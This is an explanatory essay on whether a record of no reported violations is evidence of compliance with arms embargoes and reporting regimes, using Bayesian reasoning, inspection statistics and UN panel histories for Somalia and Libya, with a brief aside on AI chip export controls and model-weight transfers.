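# Does the absence of reported violations show compliance with arms embargoes and reporting regimes?

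## Embargoes, reporting duties and how a violation comes to light

An arms embargo is a legal ban on supplying weapons, or related goods and help, to a country or an armed group. The United Nations Security Council, the European Union and other groups of states impose embargoes, usually to keep weapons out of a war or to press a government into changing its conduct. The UN had 14 embargoes in force during 2025 and the EU had 22, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Reporting rules also require many states and companies to declare what they have bought, sold or built.

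Officials who run an arms embargo or reporting regime want to know whether people obey it, and the evidence closest to hand is the number of reported violations. A period or place with no reported violations has a clean record. Whether a clean record shows obedience depends on who looks for violations, what they can see, and who decides what to publish.

### What an embargo forbids and who enforces it

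The Security Council imposes its mandatory embargoes under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every member state. A typical embargo covers conventional arms, ammunition and military equipment, together with related material and services such as training or repair (LeBrun and Rigual, 2016, *Monitoring UN Arms Embargoes*). The 2011 embargo on Libya, for example, obliges all member states to prevent the "direct or indirect supply, sale or transfer" of arms to the country from or through their territory, by their nationals or on vessels under their flag (UN News, *Security Council imposes sanctions on Libyan authorities*).

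The duty is to prevent supply, so a state can breach it without selling anything. *Multilateral embargoes on arms and dual-use items*, Bromley and Wezeman's review of events in 2017, describes a case from Yemen. UN investigators there identified missile remnants and drones of Iranian origin that had reached the country after the embargo began. They concluded that Iran was in breach because it had failed to take the necessary measures to stop the supply. Under that wording, they did not have to show who had shipped the missiles.

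Most embargoes also leave much of the arms trade legal. SIPRI's *Arms embargoes* lists 14 UN embargoes now in force. Eight apply only to non-governmental forces, including those on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti and Yemen, and the embargo on Sudan covers only the Darfur region. Others have allowed deliveries to a government if somebody notifies the UN or asks its permission beforehand. The same shipment can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on who receives the weapons and whether the UN was notified or asked beforehand. The alleged violations of 2017 ranged from large arms shipments to a mere failure to notify, according to Bromley and Wezeman, so a simple count of violations treats very different breaches alike.

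The UN has no customs service or police force to enforce its arms embargoes. States enforce them, normally by writing the embargo into national law, which their customs officers, police and courts then apply. *High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions* (Eckert, Carisch and Rickard-Martin, 2015) points out that Security Council resolutions generally bind private traders and insurgents only through national law. If a state has never passed such a law, its arms dealers may face no prosecution at home for breaking the embargo.

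### Committees and panels

The Security Council normally creates a separate sanctions committee to oversee each set of sanctions. All 15 Council members sit on the committee, which considers requests for exceptions, asks states what they are doing to comply, and takes up allegations of breaches. It decides by consensus, so a single member can hold up a decision.

The committees sit in New York, far from the airstrips and border posts where violations happen. Kapoor (2024), in *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, traces how the Council came to use outside investigators from the mid-1990s, after committees had struggled to monitor compliance from headquarters. These investigators are usually called a panel of experts. They are independent, and the UN appoints them to look for breaches of a set of sanctions and report them. LeBrun and Rigual give an average panel size of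 five people, hired as consultants for a year at most. Recruitment can begin only once the Council has authorised the panel, so some panels have had seven or eight months left to investigate.

Panel members can write to governments and companies, travel, interview suspects, search shipping databases and social media, and, if a state invites them, examine weapons it has seized. They cannot search a warehouse or compel anyone to answer. Kapoor notes that they have no judicial or subpoena powers and that states often leave their questions partly or wholly unanswered. In 2016 the panel on North Korea reported that about 40 per cent of its requests went unanswered. The work can also be dangerous. In 2017 two members of the group on the Democratic Republic of the Congo were killed while investigating in a village in the Kasai region.

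Some embargoes have no panel. In June 2024, by Kapoor's count, nine expert bodies served ten of the 14 UN sanctions committees, and the other four had none. The gap is wider outside the UN. Bromley and Wezeman found no systematic mechanism for monitoring compliance with EU or Arab League embargoes, and nine of the 21 EU embargoes in 2017 had no UN counterpart whose panel might have monitored the same flows of arms. A short list of known violations of one of those nine embargoes would have been little evidence of compliance, because nobody was responsible for compiling it.

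### Bans, self-reporting and licences

People who break an arms embargo do not announce it, so knowledge of a breach has to come from someone else, such as a neighbouring government, a port official, a journalist or a panel.

Under transparency regimes, by contrast, each state reports on itself. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, for instance, must report on their arms trade every year, and SIPRI finds significant gaps in the reports they submit. Failure to report is easy to detect because anyone can count the missing reports. A report that leaves out half the year's sales is much harder to spot because it looks like an honest one. Somalia's government has had a similar duty to tell the UN about its arms purchases in advance. According to Bromley and Wezeman, monitors found that over two years it had given only partial notice of some deliveries and no notice of others. The monitors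 could tell only because they had information about the deliveries from other sources.

Export controls are national laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending listed goods abroad. The lists cover weapons and dual-use goods, which are civilian items with military uses. A licensing agency reviews the buyer and the stated purpose before approving or refusing a licence. After delivery, it may carry out an end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. The check guards against diversion, the transfer of goods from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one. Licensing gives the agency records that the monitors of a ban rarely have, but only on sellers who applied. Finding diversion can also be awkward for the agency, because it may have approved the shipment itself.

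Arms embargoes, export licensing and treaty reporting overlap in practice. A state usually enforces an embargo by refusing export licences, and may then report its remaining exports under a treaty.

### From the act to the published report

If a lorry carries rifles across a border to a militia under embargo, several steps must follow in turn before the delivery appears in a published UN report, and any of them can fail.

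Fear of exposure may stop an arms shipment from setting out, in which case a record showing no violation is correct. LeBrun and Rigual interviewed 17 people who had served on panels, and some gave examples in which monitoring had made breaking an embargo less worthwhile and had probably prevented certain kinds of violation. One thought it essential to be visible and constantly meet soldiers and militiamen, whatever ended up in the report.

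If the lorry does cross, someone outside the deal has to notice before the violation can be reported. A government can prevent this by closing the area, and the panel members told LeBrun and Rigual that governments under embargo had denied them access to particular places. Even friendly witnesses may not pass on what they know. One UN peacekeeping mission issued a report on a weapons delivery without informing the panel responsible for the embargo.

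A state that discovers a violation may have reasons not to report it. The UN 1737 Committee's *The 1737 Committee and Its Panel of Experts* (2010), a fact sheet on the sanctions against Iran, asked any state that discovered a violation, or had reasonable grounds to suspect one, to report it as soon as possible, and within five working days if it came to light in certain cargo inspections. But the fact sheet also acknowledges that states may be unwilling to share information that would reveal their intelligence sources. A state may also be a party to the deal. In August 2016 Egyptian authorities helped to seize 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades from a North Korean ship. According to Bromley and Wezeman, several sources later indicated that the intended customer was the Egyptian military.

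An investigator then has to confirm the story. The committee can write to the states involved, and the panel compares their answers with its other evidence. The inquiry can end here for lack of support. One of LeBrun and Rigual's interviewees described a committee that wanted its panel to look only at non-state groups. According to the interviewee, when the investigators proposed to follow leads to government actors, they were refused travel authorisation and support. The interviewee is anonymous, and LeBrun and Rigual say they could not verify such accounts from public information, though several panel members told them of political interference.

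Finally, the committee has to release the finding, and its members may want to protect their allies. Kapoor reports that permanent members of the Council have sometimes tried to delay reports that accused them or their partners. Wider disputes can also stall the committees' work. After the UN sanctions on Iran came back into force, the United States complained at a Council meeting that two members had blocked the Iran committee's regular 90-day report, according to a United Nations transcript. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) describes how the same dispute had kept the Council from agreeing on that year's committee leaders as of August 2026.

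A lack of published information at the end of this process does not always mean neglect. States may report in confidence, and the Iran panel sent its incident reports only to the committee. LeBrun and Rigual heard of panel members who worked quietly with police and prosecutors, with results that never appeared in a panel report. Eckert and colleagues recommended that panels give the names of suspected violators to the committee privately and keep them out of published reports, partly because publication could tip off a suspect. This is sensible from a prosecutor's point of view, but it removes some of the evidence for outsiders who judge compliance by the published record.

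### Four statements that sound alike

"There have been no violations" can mean that no violation occurred, that nobody detected one, that nobody reported one, or that nobody proved one. People easily confuse these meanings.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 lorries take rifles to a militia under embargo in a year. Villagers and soldiers notice eight of them and report five to the panel monitoring the embargo, which confirms two. If the panel runs out of time and confirms none, nobody has proved a violation, although the panel has five reports on file. If the villagers are too frightened to talk and the soldiers keep quiet, nobody has reported a violation, although witnesses saw eight lorries. If all the lorries travel unseen at night, nobody has detected a violation. In each of these last three cases, 20 loads of rifles still arrive, but an outsider relying on the published record alone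 cannot distinguish them from a year in which no lorries came and no violation occurred.

The standard of proof also varies. Kapoor cites the view that panels apply something like a preponderance of evidence, meaning more likely than not, rather than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. UN lawyers reportedly advise panels to find two independent sources for each allegation, but it is unclear how consistently they follow this advice. The panel on Sudan began attaching a level of confidence to each alleged violation, so readers could at least see how firm each finding was.

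Reports of violations can be wrong, and a panel that drops an investigation for lack of evidence may never clear the person it named. More often, the dispute is never settled. In August 2017 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank in London, attributed North Korea's rapid progress with missiles to engines it had recently acquired from abroad, possibly from the Ukrainian design office Yuzhnoye. Yuzhnoye denied this and, as evidence of its controls, cited the conviction of two North Koreans caught trying to steal information from it in 2011. Rwanda also objected when the group of experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo linked it to the M23 rebels in 2012, but several donors found the report convincing enough to suspend aid. A denial alone settles little, since guilty and innocent governments have equal reason to issue one. Still, counts of violations will be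 too high in some places if they include every allegation, and too low in others if they include only published findings.

### The same arrangements in AI

Rules for artificial intelligence use the same methods. AI chips, the processors that train and run large models, are subject to export controls that rely on licences and end-use checks, and some chips are smuggled. Duties to report large training runs or serious incidents rely on developers to report on themselves, as a transparency regime relies on states. Limits on transferring model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, resemble an embargo, but weights are a file that can be copied and sent abroad without physical shipment or customs paperwork.

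## When the absence of reports is evidence of compliance

Officials can use Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much the absence of reported violations should raise their confidence in compliance.

### Bayes' rule for a clean record

The calculation starts from the prior, which is how probable compliance seemed before anyone looked at the record. It also needs the probability of a clean record if people keep the rules, and the probability of one if they break them:

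P(compliance given a clean record) = prior × P(clean if kept) ÷ [prior × P(clean if kept) + (1 − prior) × P(clean if broken)]

Suppose a country is initially judged 50 per cent likely to be complying with an embargo, and nobody reports violations that did not happen, so a compliant country always has a clean record. If a country that breaks the embargo has a 10 per cent chance of being detected and reported, it will still have a clean record 90 per cent of the time. A clean record then raises the probability of compliance only to about 53 per cent (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.45)). If the chance of detection and reporting is 90 per cent, a clean record raises the probability to about 91 per cent (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05)).

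The likelihood ratio expresses this as one number, the probability of a clean record if the rules are kept divided by its probability if they are broken. Here the ratio is about 1.1 with the weak monitoring and 10 with the strong. The table shows the result for other priors, again assuming no false alarms.

| Prior belief in compliance | After a clean record, if violations had a 10% chance of coming to light | 50% chance | 90% chance |
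|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 33% | 71% |
| 50% | 53% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% | 91% | 95% | 99% |

When no violations are reported, an official who was already 90 per cent sure of compliance becomes 91 per cent sure with hardly any monitoring, while an undecided official reaches the same figure with very good monitoring. Both could tell a parliament that they are 91 per cent confident, but the first has learned almost nothing from the absence of reports, so anyone who doubts her starting point has no reason to accept her conclusion.

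False reports of violations make a clean record weaker evidence of compliance. If a fifth of compliant countries are falsely accused, the likelihood ratio with strong monitoring falls from 10 to 8. If monitors accuse compliant countries as often as violators, the ratio is 1 and a clean record has no bearing on whether a country complied.

The philosopher of science Elliott Sober examines the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence in *Absence of evidence and evidence of absence*, with missing fossils as a central example. Suppose nobody has found fossils of creatures intermediate between two species. Sober measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, so the missing fossils count against a common ancestor only to the extent that a common ancestor would have made finding them more probable. Because fossils rarely form, their absence is only weak evidence.

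However, the absence of reports is always some evidence of compliance, provided that violations could have led to reports. Econlib, an economics website, quotes a short proof by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The probability of a claim before anyone looks for signs of it is a weighted average of its probability if they find a sign and its probability if they find none. If finding a sign would raise the probability, finding none must lower it.

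Sometimes an investigation could not have detected violations even if they had occurred. The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who trawls with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. The net could not have caught smaller fish, so their absence from the catch is no evidence that they don't exist. Sober treats this as an observation selection effect, where the method of looking limits what anyone can see. A UN panel that cannot enter the government-held half of a country has the same problem when it finds no violations there.

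A defender of the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" might reserve the word "evidence" for cases with objective probabilities. An inspector who picks sites at random, for example, knows her chance of visiting a guilty one. An official who guesses that the panel would have caught most shipments also has a reason to believe in compliance, but that reason is only as good as the guess. Most judgements about embargoes rest on this weaker kind of reason.

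A longer clean record is stronger evidence of compliance only if each year brings a new chance of detection. If a persistent violator runs an independent 10 per cent risk of exposure each year, the probability of ten clean years is about 35 per cent, and ten such years would raise a prior probability of compliance of 50 per cent to about 74 per cent. But if the smugglers use an airstrip that nobody ever watches, ten clean years are no more informative than one.

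### What a count of violations measures

Similar reasoning applies when there are some reports. On average:

reported violations = actual violations × detection rate × reporting rate

The detection rate is the share of violations noticed by someone who can report them. The reporting rate is the share of detected violations that reach a published report. In the earlier example, 20 lorries carried rifles to a militia, witnesses noticed eight, and the panel confirmed two. The detection rate was 40 per cent. Counting only the confirmed cases as published, the reporting rate was 25 per cent, so one delivery in ten entered the record.

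Ten reports can result from 12 violations if monitors notice 90 per cent of violations and publish about 93 per cent of those they notice, or from 100 violations if they notice 20 per cent and publish half of those. Comparisons between countries or years can therefore mislead, because these rates may differ. If a government doubles its customs patrols, the number of reports may double with no change in smuggling. Estimates of how many AI chips smugglers move also depend on the assumed detection rate.

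When there are no reports, it is more useful to ask how probable that would be for a given amount of smuggling than to divide the number of reports by the reporting rate, which always gives zero. If each delivery independently has a 10 per cent chance of being reported, there is a 90 per cent chance that a single delivery goes unreported, but only a 12 per cent chance that 20 deliveries all do. Even with poor monitoring, an absence of reports can therefore be fair evidence against large-scale smuggling, though it is almost no evidence against a single shipment.

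It matters a great deal whether each delivery is detected independently of the others. If one colonel controls the only road and everyone who lives along it fears him, either several deliveries will come to light or none will, so twenty are nearly as easy to hide as one.

### Random inspections and the rule of three

Inspectors who choose sites at random can estimate the most they are likely to have missed. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained the method to surgeons, some of whom were claiming operations with no deaths or complications. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in *n* cases and *n* is above 30, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3 ÷ *n*.

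If a share *p* of sites are in violation, the chance that *n* random inspections all find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Sixty clean inspections therefore give an upper bound of about 5 per cent on the violation rate. The bound shrinks as inspections accumulate but never reaches zero. In Cook's (2010) *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, a proofreader who finds no errors in 20 pages can put the share of faulty pages below 15 per cent. After 200 clean pages, the figure is 1.5 per cent.

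This assumes that inspectors will find a violation at any site that has one. If they miss half of the violating sites they visit, the rate they observe will on average be half the true rate, so 60 clean inspections put an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the true rate.

The 95 per cent means that if at least 5 per cent of sites were in violation, 60 random inspections would all come up clean less than one time in 20. The likely rate may be much lower than 5 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound to be cautious may lead to worse decisions later, and recommends a prior that draws on all the available information. Suppose a reporting regime covers 2,000 sites. An agency that plans on the 5 per cent bound will prepare for 100 violators. If every possible rate seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives an expected rate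 of 1 in 62 after the 60 clean inspections, or about 32 violators. If earlier evidence equivalent to 100 inspections pointed to a rate of 1 per cent, the expected number is about 12.

Veterinary authorities have taken this kind of reasoning further than most, because countries that want to sell cattle need to show buyers that the animals are healthy. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes how the authorities turn "no cases found" into a probability that a herd or country is free of a disease. Because they cannot test every animal with a perfect test, they choose a low level of infection, called the design prevalence, and assume that the disease would be at least that common if it were present. Then they calculate the probability that their testing would have found it. They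 start from the hypothesis that the disease is present and reject it only if enough good testing finds no cases. They usually assume that there are no false alarms, because they investigate every positive result until they have confirmed it or ruled it out.

The Minnesota study *Use of a voluntary testing program to study the spatial epidemiology* applied this approach to Johne's disease in dairy herds. The researchers assumed that a milk test would catch 52 per cent of infected cows, and that 10 per cent of the animals in an infected herd would have the disease. Under those assumptions, a very large herd would need 57 negative tests for 95 per cent confidence, compared with 29 if the test were perfect. The researchers excluded herds that had no positive cow but had tested too few animals to show reliably that they were free of the disease.

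The simple rule of three also requires every site to have the same chance of inspection. Suppose officials class a tenth of a large population of exporters as high-risk and inspect 60 of those firms at random, finding no violations. If high-risk firms are five times as likely to violate the rules as the rest, the upper bound of 5 per cent for them implies a bound of only 1.4 per cent for all exporters. But if the firms classed as lower-risk are actually five times as likely to violate the rules, the same 60 results are compatible with an overall rate of 23 per cent. Targeting can make inspections much more efficient, and *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* includes formulas for it, but the resulting estimate depends on how well officials know where the risk is.

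Announced inspections may have little chance of catching anything, because a warehouse manager with a week's notice can move the rifles. If each inspection catches a tenth of violations, 60 clean inspections put an upper bound of only about 50 per cent on the violation rate. If inspections catch none, there is no bound. Inspectors cannot work out their chance of detection from the clean results, so they need to get it from another source, as nuclear inspectors do when they use similar sampling formulas to plan their visits.

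### Deterrence and evasion

Cattle diseases do not read the inspection schedule. Arms dealers may, and their response can push the number of reports down for opposite reasons.

Suppose a dealer pays $600,000 for rifles that a militia will buy for $1 million. If he would lose only the shipment when exposed, he can expect a profit as long as the chance of exposure is below 40 per cent. If he would also have to pay a $1 million fine, that chance must be below 20 per cent. Above 20 per cent, a dealer who faces the fine and cares only about money will not make the shipment, and the absence of reports correctly indicates compliance. This fits the view of some former panel members that their presence had prevented violations, although deterred shipments leave little evidence to check it against.

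Below that point the dealer ships the rifles, and he has good reason to spend part of his profit on hiding the shipment, perhaps by using a front company or a longer route. Heyes (1994), writing about environmental regulation, refers to extensive anecdotal evidence that companies in the United States and elsewhere had made their activities harder to inspect. Other economists have treated such efforts as an investment in concealment.

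Suppose smugglers make 20 shipments a year and half are detected, producing ten reports. After a new panel starts work, reports fall to four a year. The panel may have deterred all but five shipments and detected 80 per cent of those, or smugglers may still be making 20 shipments and have learned to hide 80 per cent of them. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence from a channel that smugglers have not learned to avoid, such as serial numbers on rifles that soldiers recover after a battle.

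Deterrence can also affect the prior, which is the probability of compliance before anyone looks at the record. Dealers who know that monitoring is strong and penalties are severe are more likely to comply, so a clean record supports a belief that was already reasonable. When monitoring is weak, dealers have more reason to break the embargo and are less likely to be caught, so the prior is lower and a clean record raises it less.

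Past detection rates can also overstate how well a panel detects smuggling now, because the smugglers who continue under strong monitoring are disproportionately those who expect to escape it. A panel that used to catch 80 per cent of shipments, many of them sent by careless amateurs, may catch a much smaller share once only careful professionals remain.

### High compliance with undemanding rules

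Even an accurate record with no violations may show very little about whether the rule changed anything. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, against what they called the managerial school. Scholars in that school had found that states generally comply with their international agreements, with little enforcement. They blamed most failures on vague treaty language, governments' lack of capacity, or social and economic changes beyond governments' control. They recommended practical help, better dispute settlement, and more openness.

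Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but disputed the inference from it, using a story about school orchestras. A school board member cuts rehearsals by 75 per cent, then counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district and a better-funded one. The counts are low and about equal, so she concludes that rehearsals do not matter. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. States also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules that they expect to break.

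This argument depends on the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues illustrated the point with a model of two countries that each begin with 100 per cent tariffs. As the agreed cuts grow deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so longer punishments are needed to sustain the treaty. In their example, the threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

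Their evidence came mostly from arms control, trade and the environment. The interim agreement of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers at a time when the United States had none under construction. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging emissions under the Montreal Protocol came before its ratification. Compliance with rules like these may be real, but it is poor evidence that states would obey a rule that required them to give something up.

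The naval treaty that the great powers agreed in Washington after the First World War required more of its members, and they complied less well. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, and two American aircraft carriers were also well over their limit. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who argued that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Governments had strong reasons to cheat under this treaty, and a count of the violations the United States knew about would have been much too low.

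The argument does not fit every case. Downs and colleagues themselves list some arms agreements from the end of the Cold War that made deep cuts without enforcement provisions. They suspected that these cuts were less deep than they appeared, because the Soviet political system that might have resisted them no longer existed. They may be right, but depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the treaty.

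From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. Regulators then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance was almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Members of the managerial school credited openness. Downs and colleagues replied that ports could turn away or detain ships without the right certificate, which would cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations seem partly right, since an inspector in port can see whether a ship has the tanks and can also stop it from leaving. The clean record is reassuring because the rule was demanding and a violation would have been hard to hide.

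Later research has tried to separate the effects of treaties from the characteristics of the states that join them. The test case was a commitment under International Monetary Fund rules to refrain from certain currency restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether states complied because of the commitment or because of the conditions that had led them to sign. She emphasised the second explanation, in which the treaty screens for states that would have complied anyway. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not refute constraint. They also criticised von Stein's statistical assumptions. Reanalysis with looser assumptions has since found both effects, though the constraining effect was smaller than the original research had suggested.

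The broader evidence is less favourable to treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Enforcement was the only design feature that showed potential to improve the others, which supports Downs and colleagues. But the review also found that successful treaties worked more through socialisation and norms than through long-term legal processes, which is closer to the managerial view.

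An arms embargo is easy to comply with when few people want to arm the target country, so a record of no reported violations may well be accurate. That record does not prove that the same embargo would hold if a war began and the price of rifles tripled.

### Estimating what monitors missed

Researchers can sometimes estimate an unknown detection rate from differences in what investigators find. Jonathan Feinstein developed one such method in *Detection Controlled Estimation*. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein 1991) then applied a version of it to American tax audits from 1982 and 1985.

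An audit can find nothing because the taxpayer was honest or because the examiner missed the evasion. Feinstein therefore wrote the probability of a clean audit as the probability that the taxpayer did not evade, plus the probability that the taxpayer evaded and the examiner detected none of it. He jointly estimated one equation for how much people evade, given their income, occupation and other characteristics, and another for the fraction of that evasion the examiner finds.

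The method relies heavily on differences between examiners. If two of them receive similar tax returns and one regularly finds twice as much evasion, the other is probably missing at least half. Feinstein estimated separate detection rates for the 43 examiners in each year who had at least 15 cases in the sample, and found large differences between them. On average they found about half of the evasion, so for 1985 he multiplied the detected amount by about 1.96 to estimate the total, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.6 to 2.4.

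He estimated all unpaid tax for 1987 at $83.7 billion. The tax authority's estimate was $84.9 billion, using multipliers based largely on rechecking some returns with additional records. The agreement is encouraging, although both totals used the same figures for companies and for people who had filed no return.

Feinstein's estimates also call for caution. Audits reveal only the evasion that examiners detect. If examiners find evasion on 10 per cent of returns, 20 per cent of taxpayers may be evading and examiners catching half of them, or half may be evading and examiners catching 20 per cent of them. Feinstein needed further assumptions to choose between such possibilities, and in effect he measured the other examiners against the most successful ones. If even those examiners missed a certain kind of evasion, his estimates could leave it out too. He was also troubled that examiners appeared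 to detect false deductions less well than hidden income, because tax specialists generally believe that false deductions are easier to find, as they leave a paper trail.

Applying this method to an embargo would require many comparable cases and several investigators with different rates of success. A panel of five people working on one country will rarely have enough of either.

Capture-recapture needs less data. Ecologists use it to estimate fish numbers by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose a UN panel finds 12 illegal shipments and a group of journalists, working independently, finds 10, with 4 shipments on both lists. The panel found 4 of the journalists' 10 shipments, which suggests that it finds about 40 per cent of all shipments. If its 12 shipments are 40 per cent of the total, there were about 30. The two lists together contain 18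 different shipments, so neither group found the other 12 or so.

When the numbers are small, a slight change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. With 3 shipments in common the estimate would be 40, and with 5 it would be 24. The calculation also depends on the two sources being independent. If the journalists follow up the panel's leads, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. With 8 shipments in common, for example, it would be only 15. The estimate will also be too low if some shipments are easy for both to find and others are hidden from both. If the panel works mainly in the north and the journalists in the south, there will be too little overlap and the estimate will be too high.

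Neither method can estimate the detection rate from a record with no reported violations, because there is no overlap to count and no difference between examiners to compare. The rate then has to come from another time or place where monitors did find violations, or from a test in which somebody stages a violation to see whether monitors notice it.

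## UN monitoring reports: what happens to the count when monitors arrive or leave

The UN has run some embargoes for years without investigators before appointing a panel of experts. It has also lost panels while the sanctions they monitored stayed in force. Each change is a rough natural experiment. If reported violations jump when a panel starts work and vanish when it stops, while weapons keep arriving at about the same rate, the count mostly reflects the amount of monitoring, and a low count is weak evidence of compliance.

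But weapons rarely arrive at a constant rate. A ceasefire may reduce demand for rifles in the month a panel begins work, or the panel may deter some dealers. A fair comparison therefore needs evidence of deliveries that does not depend on whether monitors were present at the time. Somalia comes closest to providing this, because its first panel also investigated shipments from the years before the panel was created.

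### Somalia before and after its first panel

The Security Council placed Somalia under an arms embargo in January 1992, and reports of violations followed almost at once. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes the early warnings in its *Special Research Report No. 4* (2008). In March, the UN Secretary-General reported that the main factions were accusing each other of receiving arms from the region. In April he asked the Council to consider arrangements for monitoring the embargo, and in July he reported no change in the flow of arms from outside. The Council left enforcement mostly to Somalia's neighbours, several of which had allies among the factions.

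The last UN troops left Somalia in March 1995. In the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 751 (1992)* (1998), the sanctions committee stated that it "does not have any specific monitoring mechanism" and relied solely on states and organisations for information. It then wrote that during the reporting period "no violations were brought to the attention of the Committee."

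The committee did not claim that anyone was obeying the embargo. It had met once that year, on 6 January, to elect its officers, and did not meet again until 20 December 1999. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 985 (1995)* (1998), dated four days earlier, contains almost the same two sentences from the committee for Liberia. Both committees were probably using standard wording for a year in which nobody had written to them.

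The UN had no reported violations of its arms embargo on Somalia in 1998. In 2002 the Security Council asked for a plan for a panel that could "generate independent information on violations", according to UN News' *Security Council takes steps to shore up arms embargo against Somalia* (2002). That September the Secretary-General appointed three investigators for six months. They worked from Nairobi because UN security rules kept them out of Mogadishu. Their *Report of the Panel of Experts on Somalia* (2003) nevertheless described a "clear pattern of violation" going back to January 1992. They investigated selected cases rather than counting every violation, writing that "any attempt to document and catalogue all of the activities would be pointless".

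Several of their cases predated the panel. In June 1992 the ship *Nadia* left Poland with rifles, rocket launchers, more than three million rounds of ammunition, and papers naming the Latvian defence ministry as the buyer. The crew unloaded 300 rifles and some of the ammunition in Latvia, then met another vessel off the Somali coast and transferred the remaining cargo over several nights. In June 1997, according to a militia leader, Ethiopia supplied his men with about 1,000 assault rifles. In February 1999 the *Yohana*, operated by an Eritrean state company, brought six armoured vehicles and three million rounds to the port of Marka. The panel confirmed the ship's visit from the log of a food-aid ship that had been kept waiting.

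The evidence for 1998 itself is thinner. The only securely dated delivery is of 4,500 military uniforms, with boots and belts, which a Dubai freight company sent by air to Mogadishu in July for the faction leader Hussein Aideed. The panel also described three cargo flights from Eritrea, and Aideed admitted that two of them had carried arms and ammunition. But the panel dated these flights to January 1999 in one paragraph and cited a landing log from January 1998 in another. The later date seems more likely, because Eritrea was arming Aideed as part of a war with Ethiopia that began in May 1998. If so, the arms flights came after the committee's year without reported violations. Compliance in 1998 is still very hard to believe, because the panel found that neighbouring states and others had supplied the factions regularly since 1992, though this wider finding does not identify specific arms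 shipments in 1998.

The committee's next annual report, the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 751 (1992)* (1999), cites the Council's deep concern at recent reports of illicit deliveries and does not mention an absence of violations. The committee still had no means of monitoring, so some violations were evidently conspicuous enough to come to light without a panel.

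Many people had already known about the weapons. Security Council Report describes overwhelming reports from the media and UN officials during the 1990s. At best, the committee passed this information to the accused governments, which ignored or rejected it. The panel added that some UN agencies had known of apparent violations that could have been verified and reported to the committee. In the earlier formula for reported violations, the detection rate was probably reasonable and the reporting rate was close to zero. Appointing the panel raised both, but the increase in the reporting rate may have mattered more.

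A change in the rules also explains part of the contrast. In July 2002 the Council spelled out that the embargo covered financing, technical advice and military training. Some of the conduct in the 2003 report, such as cash gifts from Arab governments and training for militias, might therefore not have counted as a violation in 1998, although the rifles and ammunition of 1992, 1997 and 1999 would have counted in any year.

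Monitoring did not stop the deliveries. The panel saw militiamen with apparently new weapons standing beside leaders who were denying having received any. In 2006 its successor reported that arms and money for arms were flowing "like a river", and in November of that year it named ten states as suppliers, most of which denied it. By 2008, according to the monitors, the quantity and variety of weapons entering Somalia had reached their highest level since the early 1990s. The rising number of findings therefore reflected more smuggling as well as more monitoring. The monitors had recommended freezing violators' assets, but the Council had not done so, and exposure without a penalty gave dealers little reason to stop.

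### Libya's permanent panel

Libya has had a panel since 2011, so investigators have been in place while the number of deliveries has risen and fallen. In March 2021 the panel called the arms embargo "totally ineffective". Later that year it found that deliveries had become less intense, but it repeated the verdict.

The two findings are compatible. The warring sides had signed a ceasefire in October 2020, so the fall in violations was probably real, and a drop in monitoring is a less likely explanation because the same panel was watching before and after. But the panel was judging whether the embargo could stop a supplier who wanted to deliver. If a militia orders fewer shells because it has stopped firing them, violations fall without anyone obeying the embargo.

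The panel's March 2026 report, which covered October 2024 to February 2026, was no more favourable. It found continuous breaches of the embargo, according to Lester (2026), in *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report*. The panel named Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye as states in breach and held three individuals responsible for violations. The number of states named is a poor measure of how much military equipment arrived, because one state might be listed for a single vessel and another for a long series of flights. The report also covers 17 months, so its total is not directly comparable with that of a report covering 12.

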